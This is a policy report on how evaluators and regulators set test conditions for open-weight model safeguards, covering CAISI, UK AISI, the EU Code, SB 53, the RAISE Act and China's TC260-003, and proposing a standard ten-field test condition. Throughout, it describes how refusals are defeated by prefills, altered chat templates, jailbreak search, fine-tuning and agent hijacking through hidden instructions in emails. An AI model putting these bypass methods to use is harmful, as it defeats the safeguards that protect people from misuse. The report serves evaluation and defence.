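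The International Network deals with the conflict by separating grading from generation. Every model should be graded with the same criteria and by the same graders. How far to standardise the prompts and settings that produce the answers depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If the aim is to measure what a model can do, the Network favours the conditions that bring out its best performance, since a badly suited prompt reveals little about the model's ability. NIST's draft includes both comparability and performance optimisation as design principles, and evaluators have to decide which matters more based on their objective. CAISI adds that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behaviour.

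CAISI's own practice is a compromise between uniform settings and those the developer recommends. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it kept the agent software and computing budget the same across models so that the results were comparable, but used DeepSeek's recommended system prompt and sampling settings for DeepSeek's model. Even when the budget is equal across models, its size can affect the results. According to a summary in *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK AI Security Institute's blog index, raising the limit on computing changes how capable agents appear and how fast the leading models seem to improve.

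The Network's answer is sensible for capability tests but helps much less with refusal tests, where the "best" prompt is the most effective attack. Using one attack on every model favours models that happen to resist it, as FAR.AI's results for different prefills showed. Tailoring the attack to each model avoids this, but the result then also depends on how much effort the testers put into each model.

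Under the principle of external validity, the Network wants tests to reflect, as far as practical, how people will use the model, and gives the example of a customer-facing application. This is difficult for open-weight models because no single configuration can represent how people will use downloaded weights. The EU Code's clause on expected use raises the same difficulty.

### Separate questions for tuning and for results

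Searching for the best prompt can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50 percent with every prompt. If the results were independent, the highest-scoring prompt would score about 63 percent on average. They won't be fully independent because the questions are the same, so the real error would be smaller, but the tester would still report a gain that came from luck.

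The International Network calls the failure to separate tuning from final testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three groups that don't overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings;
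- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, which the tester doesn't look at during tuning and uses only for the reported result.

With a benchmark of 200 questions, a tester might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final result. A score of 50 percent on 46 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points, so on a small benchmark this protection makes the result much less precise. The Network calls these proportions a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

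The same problem arises when a tester chooses among attacks. If a tester tries 23 prefills on one set of harmful requests and reports only the highest success rate, that rate will tend to overstate how well the chosen prefill works on new requests. The Network doesn't discuss this case, because it leaves safeguard tests out of scope.

### Settings to record and faults to fix

The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and to record the model version, the company that served it and the relevant settings, including prompt templates. It also asks them to record the settings they tried and discarded. The serving company matters because two companies can run the same weights with different length limits or degrees of quantisation (storing the weights as less precise numbers to save memory). Even with the temperature set to zero, the output can vary with how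 the server groups requests.

Evaluators should document whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. If they tried to jailbreak the model, they should describe their methods and the effects. In the hypothetical chemistry test, evaluators who followed this advice would disclose that the model's refusals were active, so readers would be less likely to mistake its 36 percent score for its full ability.

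This rule is useful for reporting, but it isn't a safeguard test. The Network excludes red-teaming from the document, including automated tests of refusals, and says future publications may cover it. The document therefore gives no advice on which jailbreaks to try or how to grade a harmful answer when measuring refusals. Even for capability tests, the Network admits there is no robust way to avoid unwanted refusals and suggests checking the logs for them.

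The Network's section on debugging lists a misconfigured chat template, along with quantisation and software bugs, among the things that can leave a model in a "degraded state". It advises evaluators to catch such problems by comparing their early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This is the right approach for a capability test, because a broken template can lower a capable model's scores. But a person trying to get past refusals may break the template on purpose. An evaluator who followed the Network's advice would repair the template and might never record how the model responded to harmful requests without it.

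The check is weak if the evaluator uses only the exploratory set, as the Network suggests. If a faulty template lowers a model's accuracy from 90 to 70 percent, the model will still get at least four out of five questions right more than half the time. CAISI ran a stronger check on GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two whole benchmarks.

For a safeguard test, the document excludes every condition in the table below. The readings therefore apply to capability tests only.

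| Condition | What the Network asks for | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Log inputs and record settings | Recording it is implied; changing it is left open |
| Chat template | Look for misconfigured templates | Named as a fault to fix |
| Prefill | Nothing specific | Left open |
| Raw completion | Nothing specific | Left open |
| Adversarial prompting | Document any jailbreaks and their effects | Recording it is named; trying it is left open |
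| Sampling settings | Document and justify them | Recording them is named; changing them is left open |
| Number of attempts | Run several trials per question | Named |
| Tools and scaffolding | Consult other guidance on agents | Excluded |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing specific | Left open |
| Safeguards on or off | Document and justify the choice | Recording it is named; testing both is left open |

### CAISI's tests of open-weight models

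CAISI's first major evaluation of Chinese open-weight models covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, still responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally instead of through the company's hosted service. The article gives ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the US models, presumably from a different breakdown of the results.

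These rates show that a published jailbreak was enough to defeat DeepSeek's refusals, but they are weaker evidence that the US models' refusals would hold. The US models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, whose larger version later did very badly in FAR.AI's prefill tests. If CAISI's average of 8 percent includes gpt-oss, it did not reveal that weakness.

CAISI's results for another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, give testers a reason to record the language of a refusal test, which none of the guidelines discussed so far singles out. According to NIST, the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI was measuring political censorship, so the results don't directly show how the model handles requests for weapons or malware.

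CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published results on capability and cost but not safeguards, so the government's evaluation has no counterpart to FAR.AI's attacks on the model. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models, whereas on DeepSeek's own benchmarks it performed level with models released about two months earlier.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 describes the test configuration in the most detail. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, including the system prompt. It used a quantised version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. In the capability tests, CAISI switched off the US models' external filters to reduce refusals, but all models kept the refusals they had learned in training. In the safeguard tests, it left the US models' filters on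 and added none to GLM-5.2, to match how someone would run that model on their own machine.

CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious cyber requests and tried them with and without a jailbreak. For each model, it picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. This is a reasonable way to combine comparability and elicitation, because every model is tested against the same set of attacks and the result reflects the attack that works best on it. GLM-5.2 complied with few of the requests either way, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. It complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, with or without a jailbreak.

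When CAISI gave the model the tools to work as an agent, it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. The tasks lacked the openly malicious wording of the 30 requests, so the result doesn't show whether the tools or the wording made the difference. Even so, low compliance in a chat test can be a poor guide to how the same model will behave in other conditions.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to divert an agent from its task. It chose the best of 31 public attacks on a development set and then measured success on a separate test set, much as the International Network recommends for prompts. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer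 than the closed US ones. CAISI doesn't state whether it used separate data to choose the 30 jailbreaks. With 30 cyber requests, one changed answer moves the rate by more than 3 points.

People who run the model themselves can change much more than the filters, but the assessment mentions no prefills or altered templates, and CAISI tested no version of the model with its refusals removed. CAISI acknowledges this limit and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model "through prompting alone". FAR.AI's best prefill strategy had worked on most harmful requests to GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the series. GLM-5.2 may well be more resistant, but CAISI could have checked this by slightly changing a test it was already running.

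The tests therefore do less than the same centre recommends to developers in NIST AI 800-1, which suggests fine-tuning to maximise performance and considering a model without its safeguards. This is partly defensible, because the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI's reports compare them with American ones. Recommended settings are a fair baseline for that comparison. But a developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know the worst that people could do with them, which CAISI's method would only partly show.

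### What the UK AI Security Institute tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, has been more explicit about modified models. Its August 2025 post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, argues that tests of inputs and outputs are useful but don't let auditors assess the risks of changing a model. It recommends audits with full access to the model and calls worst-case capability tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". OpenAI had just run similar tests on gpt-oss. The post is non-binding advice and doesn't discuss prefills or chat templates.

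Some of the institute's research has used retraining as a test condition. In joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it found that removing harmful material from the training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that the same kind of filtering was also effective in open-weight protein models, which work with biological data, but was not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

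The institute has also tested models whose refusals had already been removed. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) describes an evaluation of 14 language models on long tasks that imitate the steps of real crimes. The models gave little practical help with fraud, but "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment lacks this sort of comparison. But the comparison can't show how much of the added risk came from removing refusals unless the institute also tested the original versions of the same models.

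The institute also measures how long it takes to break a model's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, reported that the institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An advantage of measuring time rather than a harmful-compliance rate is that testers don't have to choose one attack in advance. But the result depends on the testers' skill and access, so two laboratories could get very different times for the same model if only one of them allowed prefills.

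### Tests that come after release

Most of these government tests came too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's assessment is dated July 8. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek V4 Pro weights from a public website, so it could run that test only after their release. Businesses and other governments can still learn about a model's problems from such evaluations, and its developer can use the evidence in the next version.

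Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Moonshot AI opened a hosted version on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on July 23, before the weights were public. The institutes explain that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They don't give the system prompt or mention any jailbreak, prefill or altered template.

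K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit development, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Neither account explains why the two GLM-5.2 scores differ. K3 leads on either score, but the difference would matter in a closer comparison.

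During the hosted stage, the institutes had a week to test the model and publish a warning while Moonshot could still have held back the weights. According to Anzen Research, Moonshot released the weights on July 27, as planned.

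## Do laws and policies elsewhere go further?

No major American or Chinese law or policy directs developers to test published weights with a changed system prompt, an altered template or a prefill. The US federal government reportedly excluded open-weight models from its pre-release testing programme. Laws in California and New York cover the largest open-weight models but let developers choose their own tests. China sets exact numbers of test questions and pass rates, but these apply to services offered to the public.

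### The federal testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed a certain threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model.

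The order doesn't mention open weights, system prompts, templates, prefills or fine-tuning. It therefore leaves open whether the framework applies to open-weight models and how the government should test them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), White House officials showed the framework to AI companies on August 4 and defined a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, confirms that the review excluded American open-weight models. 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the review also excluded Chinese ones.

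These accounts agree, but they rely on unnamed sources because the administration didn't publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be.

The exemption concerns access before release, so CAISI can still test open weights once they are public, as it did with GLM-5.2.

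### The reasons for the exemption

The administration has published no reasons for the exemption. The nearest to an official explanation comes from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office hosted the August meeting. 观察者网 reports that he told a security conference in Las Vegas that the government wanted to support the American open-source AI ecosystem. He also said that the framework had to stay flexible and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of completion. These last two points apply equally to closed models, so only the wish to support open-source AI explains the different treatment.

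Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations signed a letter supporting open-weight models and warning against early restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, but almost the whole American technology industry opposed such reviews.

A voluntary programme also has little influence over foreign companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That is a fair reason not to expect Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, to take part, but it doesn't explain why the framework leaves out open-weight models from OpenAI or Google.

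The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without giving equal protection. This is partly right. The reported framework calls for secure storage and detailed access logs during the review, which lose most of their value if the company then publishes the weights. But the difference in lifecycle is also the best reason to test open weights early, so it is a better argument for reviewing open models differently than for exempting them.

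Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. Hall reports this view along with an example of open models helping defenders. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's platform, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Both points are stronger objections to blocking a release than to testing a model first.

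### Whether the exemption still stands

At the August 4 meeting where they announced the exemption, officials also told companies that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to do so.

凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026) reports, citing WIRED, that a White House official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once they matched the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials worried that businesses would avoid open models, even cheaper ones, if only closed models could earn the government's approval. That could discourage American companies from developing open models at all. The same officials recognised that a test of up to 30 days could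 also hold back development.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. No published text shows that the extension has taken effect, so the exemption is the last known position, though it is uncertain.

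It is also hard to tell whether open models have met the official's condition. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on a test of coding agents, but the earlier Kimi K3 completed far fewer steps of a simulated network attack than the best American models. The government's own benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't use it to check.

If the extension comes, the choice of test configuration could determine which models the framework covers. Suppose the threshold is 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. An open-weight model refuses 45 tasks and solves 50 of the other 55, so it scores 50 and is not reviewed. Someone who removes its refusals might get it to solve 80. Axios reports that officials have encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. That makes sense for a closed model, because customers will use that version. For an open-weight model,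 the NSA would also need a version without refusals. The order allows the agency to ask for one but doesn't require it to.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None was law in early December 2026. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

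A regulator with the power to block an open-weight release would have to use it before the developer uploads the weights, so it would need to decide in advance which settings to test. If a model causes harm after a user has rewritten its system prompt or retrained it, a court would have to decide how much of the harm the developer is liable for. A developer that had tested the model under those conditions would at least know what legal risk it was taking.

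### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the usual estimate, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach that, so the hypothetical company that tested only its chat website would almost certainly fall outside the law.

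SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and publishing weights makes a model available for all of these. The main duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that releases a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but not a risk assessment.

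A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must follow that framework. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. By the time it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessment, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

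SB 53 leaves every test condition to the developer, who writes the framework. One could argue that these duties imply tests of modified versions, since the law counts making a model available for modification as deployment, and some users will predictably remove the refusals. But a developer has done what SB 53 requires if its framework describes only tests under the default configuration and it runs those tests and reports them honestly.

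SB 53 could still put some pressure on a developer that relies on refusals. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would have trouble relying on that exception if it told the public that refusals made its model safe after seeing a prefill defeat them in internal tests. A company that never tested a prefill would find it easier, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to run the test.

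SB 53's other clause doesn't count harm from a model's output if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source *other than* a foundation model. A developer can't use this exception by pointing to an uncensored model that someone has already published. NIST's 2025 draft emphasizes marginal risk, which leaves much more room for that argument.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. If a standards body set test configurations for open-weight models, these developers would have to explain how they had taken the standard into account, but the law wouldn't require them to adopt it.

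### New York's RAISE Act

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which lawmakers passed in June 2025, came much closer to describing tests for open weights. It required a developer to describe in detail how it would test whether a model could be misused, modified, run with more computing power or combined with other software in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. The bill didn't mention prefills or templates, but a developer could hardly have examined misuse and modification by testing only the default configuration.

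That version also required the developer to keep records of its tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, which implied recording the system prompt, the template and the sampling settings. It banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly requires large developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act gives developers the same freedom over test conditions as SB 53 does, and neither law exempts open-weight models.

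### China's question banks and pass rates

China's rules set out the numerical requirements for a test in far more detail. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, lists basic security requirements for generative AI services. Providers use it for the assessment they complete before registering a public service with the authorities. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and keeps the same approach. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a provider that needs to register a service has good reason to follow it.

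TC260-003 requires a provider to build three banks of questions and draw samples from them.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

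The third bank is useful because a model that refused everything would fail it, despite getting a perfect score on the second. The American texts and the EU's Code have no equivalent.

The questions reflect the Chinese government's priorities. The general bank covers 31 kinds of risk, including commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. The refusal bank has to cover 17 of them, in two groups: discrimination, and content that violates "core socialist values", from subversion to obscenity. A high refusal rate on these questions gives little information about how a model would respond if asked to help with a chemical weapon.

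TC260-003 does not specify a system prompt, chat template or prefill for these figures, and it sets no pass rate under attack. A provider can meet the figures using its own product's configuration. This is reasonable because the document covers services offered to the public in mainland China. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there.

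Uploading weights for others to run therefore doesn't by itself bring a developer under the standard. Many Chinese developers of open-weight models also run public chat services, so they will have assessed a model very similar to the one people download, though possibly with filters on. A Chinese company that builds a public service on someone else's weights has to assess that service, but a user abroad doesn't get this check.

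The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, deals with open models more directly. It warns that flaws in an open foundation model can spread to products that other companies build on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. The second warning describes fine-tuning by a hostile user, the threat that OpenAI simulated with gpt-oss. But the framework gives only general guidance on risks and countermeasures, and doesn't set a test for developers to run before publishing weights.

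### Pass rates compared with adversarial duties

FAR.AI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrate why a pass rate means little unless the test configuration is specified. If the model responded to a sample of 300 questions as it did to FAR.AI's direct requests, it would refuse about 299 and pass a 95 percent requirement. With FAR.AI's prefill, it would refuse about two. These figures don't predict an official result, because FAR.AI's requests differed from those in a Chinese question bank. But the same weights could pass or fail by a wide margin depending on the configuration, and a provider could choose the passing configuration without breaking a rule.

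The EU's Code has the opposite weakness. It requires providers to test safeguards under attack but doesn't set a number of requests or a maximum harmful-compliance rate. A provider whose model complied with 10 percent of harmful requests under a prefill could argue that this was robust enough, and the AI Office would have to argue that it wasn't. The Chinese figures avoid that dispute but cover only what the provider chose to test.

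| Text | Published weights | Figures for test results | Changed prompt, template or prefill | Attacks or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not mentioned; the later framework reportedly excludes them | None published | Left open | Left open |
| SB 53 | Covered above 10^26 operations | None | Left open | Left open |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Covered on similar terms | None | Left open | Left open |
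| TC260-003 | Outside its scope unless part of a public service | 90, 95 and 5 percent | Left open | Left open |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered if the model has systemic risk | None | Prefill implied if the case for release depends on refusals; the rest left open | Named |

The amended RAISE Act and SB 53 have the widest gap between what they cover and what they require. Both plainly apply to published weights, and a state can fine a developer for breaking them, but a developer could comply without changing any test setting. Lawmakers could have closed part of that gap with a single clause on modification, as New York's original bill shows, without specifying a prompt or prefill.

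## What would a standard test condition have to specify?

New York's original bill would have required developers to examine what happens when people modify a model, but two laboratories could have complied with it by running very different tests. One might have changed a sentence in the system prompt while the other retrained the model for a week. Their results would be comparable only if both had fixed the same settings in advance.

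A standard test condition would specify all of those settings. The proposal here has ten fields and eight conditions, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. It applies NIST's advice to test safeguards at each level of access an attacker might have, and the EU Code's requirement to test them under adversarial pressure. It covers only safeguard tests, which Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) likewise treats separately from capability tests.

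The table fills in the ten fields for one hypothetical condition, in which the tester starts every answer with the same short prefill. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the weight files; 16-bit weights; name and version of the serving software |
| Chat template | Hash of the template file published with the weights; log of the complete string |
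| System prompt | None, confirmed in the logged string |
| Class of prefill | Short opening that agrees to help, identical for every request, placed in the answer with the reasoning left empty |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, at most 8,000 tokens |
| Attempts per request | Five, each in a new conversation of one turn |
| Attacker's budget | None, because the prefill is fixed |
| Request set | 500 harmful requests, with a version number |
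| Grader | Named model and version, its instructions, and its error rates on answers from this condition |
| Threshold | Score at which an answer counts as harmful; highest harmful-compliance rate that passes |

### The model and the text it reads

A standard test condition would have to specify more than the model's name, because developers sometimes replace files under the same name and hosting companies may serve a quantised copy. If the version is vague, a developer could test the full-precision weights and publish a compressed copy whose refusals nobody has checked. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, already asks for more detail for its jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) lists the records an auditor should get, including the model version, the attack configuration, a registry of hashes and the type of graphics processor.

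An instruction to use "the default template" is also ambiguous, because developers sometimes correct the template file after release. A tester can alter the template by accident too. If they paste in text that already contains the template's markers and the program applies the template again, the model gets two sets of markers, and the tester will probably blame the model for the result. Logging the complete string for each request would expose the mistake.

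The system prompt needs the same check, because some templates insert one when the user supplies none. A tester who leaves it blank may still be testing the model with the developer's instructions.

Even careful testers can leave this field unclear. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, a set of jailbreak tests for hosted models that specifies most of the ten fields. It lists the system prompt among the parts of the input an attack can change, but it also says that each attack was sent as a single user message. A reader can't tell from this which attacks used the system prompt.

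### The attack and the effort behind it

The prefill field should include the text's length, whether the text is an agreement to help or only the start of the expected format, whether it is the same for every request, and whether it goes in the answer or the reasoning. These details matter because generic prefills can be much weaker than effective ones.

The exact wording of the prefill also has to be fixed, but it doesn't have to be public. The next version of the MLCommons method, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), describes attacks only by their structure and recommends controlled access to the benchmark's materials. A standards body could likewise publish the class of prefill and give the text only to approved testers.

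The attacker's budget matters whenever the tester searches for an attack instead of using a fixed one. Hours or dollars alone don't define that budget, because the tester's skill also matters. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques at random, then had an experienced tester choose 500 more combinations of the same techniques. On the hosted model Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6 percent) and 385 of the expert's (77 percent) worked on roughly three-quarters or more of the requests in at least one area of harm. Both sets were tested with the same requests and grader.

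A useful budget would state the tester's skill, the time and computing power available, and whether the tester can adapt an attack after seeing the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive searches because these cost much more. They estimate that an attacker who already has their software would spend about $58 to find a jailbreak by random search for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

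Sampling settings can also distort a result without anyone noticing. At temperature zero, the model picks the likeliest token at every step, so five attempts give nearly the same answer and add little to the first. A low length limit can cut off an answer before the harmful part. Timm and colleagues allowed some models 8,192 tokens and others up to 128,000, and found possible cutoffs in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases at the lower limit.

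For reasoning models, the settings should include the reasoning level. Timm and colleagues ran most models at a high level because extra reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so a failure there is stronger evidence of weak refusals. A developer who wants to show that refusals hold should also test the lowest level, since anyone with the weights can reduce the reasoning or skip it.

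### Attempts per request

A standard test condition would have to specify the number of attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer on 2 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Without a fixed number, a developer could correctly report 2 percent and a critic 64 percent for the same model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model tests run by the security startup Gray Swan, avoids this problem in its tests of chemical and biological safeguards by reporting the chance of a break within one attempt.

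The 64 percent assumes that every request has the same 2 percent chance of being answered. A model that always answers 10 of 500 requests and never answers the other 490 also averages 2 percent, but repeating the requests 50 times would leave the figure at 2 percent. Its developer has to fix a few topics, whereas a model with the same 2 percent chance on every request has refusals that anyone can get past by asking repeatedly. To tell them apart, a tester should try each request several times and report results for each request as well as the average.

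The number of attempts is separate from the number of turns in each conversation. An attacker can start a new conversation for each attempt, or keep talking after a refusal and reframe the request. Cisco, the network equipment company, sent 15 hosted models about 30,000 single-turn prompts and 7,000 multi-turn attacks, and the two kinds of test ranked the models differently. The example in the table uses one turn because longer conversations are hard to standardise when the tester's next message depends on the model's last reply. Timm and colleagues avoided this problem by sending the same scripted follow-up regardless of the model's answer, which is easy to repeat but less like a real conversation.

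### Requests, grader and threshold

A standard would have to specify the wording of the requests as well as their topics, or include a stated number of variations. Otherwise, one laboratory could ask bluntly and another indirectly. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals depend on familiar phrasing by rewriting harmful tasks from AILuminate, MLCommons' main safety benchmark, in styles borrowed from the humanities.

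Publishing the requests lets anyone repeat the test, but it also lets developers train on them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason. For its main benchmark, MLCommons gives developers a practice set and holds back an official one, although the first version of its jailbreak benchmark drew its requests from the practice set. A standard could use both public and private requests. If a model does much better on the public requests than on comparable private ones, its developer probably trained for the test.

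The number of requests limits what a good result can show. If a model's true harmful-compliance rate is *p*, the chance of no harmful answers to 500 independent requests is (1 − *p*)^500. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.6 percent, so a test with no harmful answers puts a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.6 percent on the rate. Trying each request five times doesn't produce 2,500 independent requests. If the set is 50 questions in ten wordings each, the number of independent requests may be closer to 50, which raises the bound to about 6 percent. The bound applies only to the configuration tested, so a test with one prefill doesn't limit what the rate might be with another.

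Graders make mistakes as well. Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score answers from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as harmful if it got at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the share of expected harmful details. On 600 answers that people had labelled, the grader wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the safe answers and missed 23.6 percent of the harmful ones.

If the same error rates held in another test, a model that complied with 1 percent of requests would appear to comply with about 3 percent, mostly because of false alarms. A model that complied with 50 percent would appear to comply with 39 percent. A model that refused all 500 requests would still produce 11 or 12 false alarms, so people would have to check the flagged answers before a developer could claim that the model refused every request.

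The purpose of the test determines which kind of grading error matters more. FAR.AI's grader rarely flags a model wrongly, which suits a public ranking. Goel and colleagues report that MLCommons instead tuned its main safety grader to avoid passing harmful answers as safe. That approach is better for deciding whether to publish weights.

A grader's error rates should be measured under the same condition as the test. Maple and colleagues found that a grader's overall accuracy could hide systematic errors on particular kinds of attack, so they published their method without scores. Prefills and altered templates could well cause similar problems, because they change how answers begin and how coherent the answers are.

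The threshold consists of the score at which one answer counts as harmful and the rate of harmful answers at which a model fails. Small differences in wording can change the result. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak "universal" in one passage if it succeeds on more than 75 percent of the requests in an area, and in another if it succeeds on at least 75 percent. Each area has 72 requests, so a jailbreak that works on 54 of them, exactly 75 percent, is universal only under the second definition.

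### Eight conditions, by level of access

Which conditions a developer should test depends on what people can change at each level of access, from a chat website to the weights.

| Condition | What the tester changes | Least access an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer default | Nothing | Chat website |
| No system prompt | Removes it, including any that the template inserts | Programming interface |
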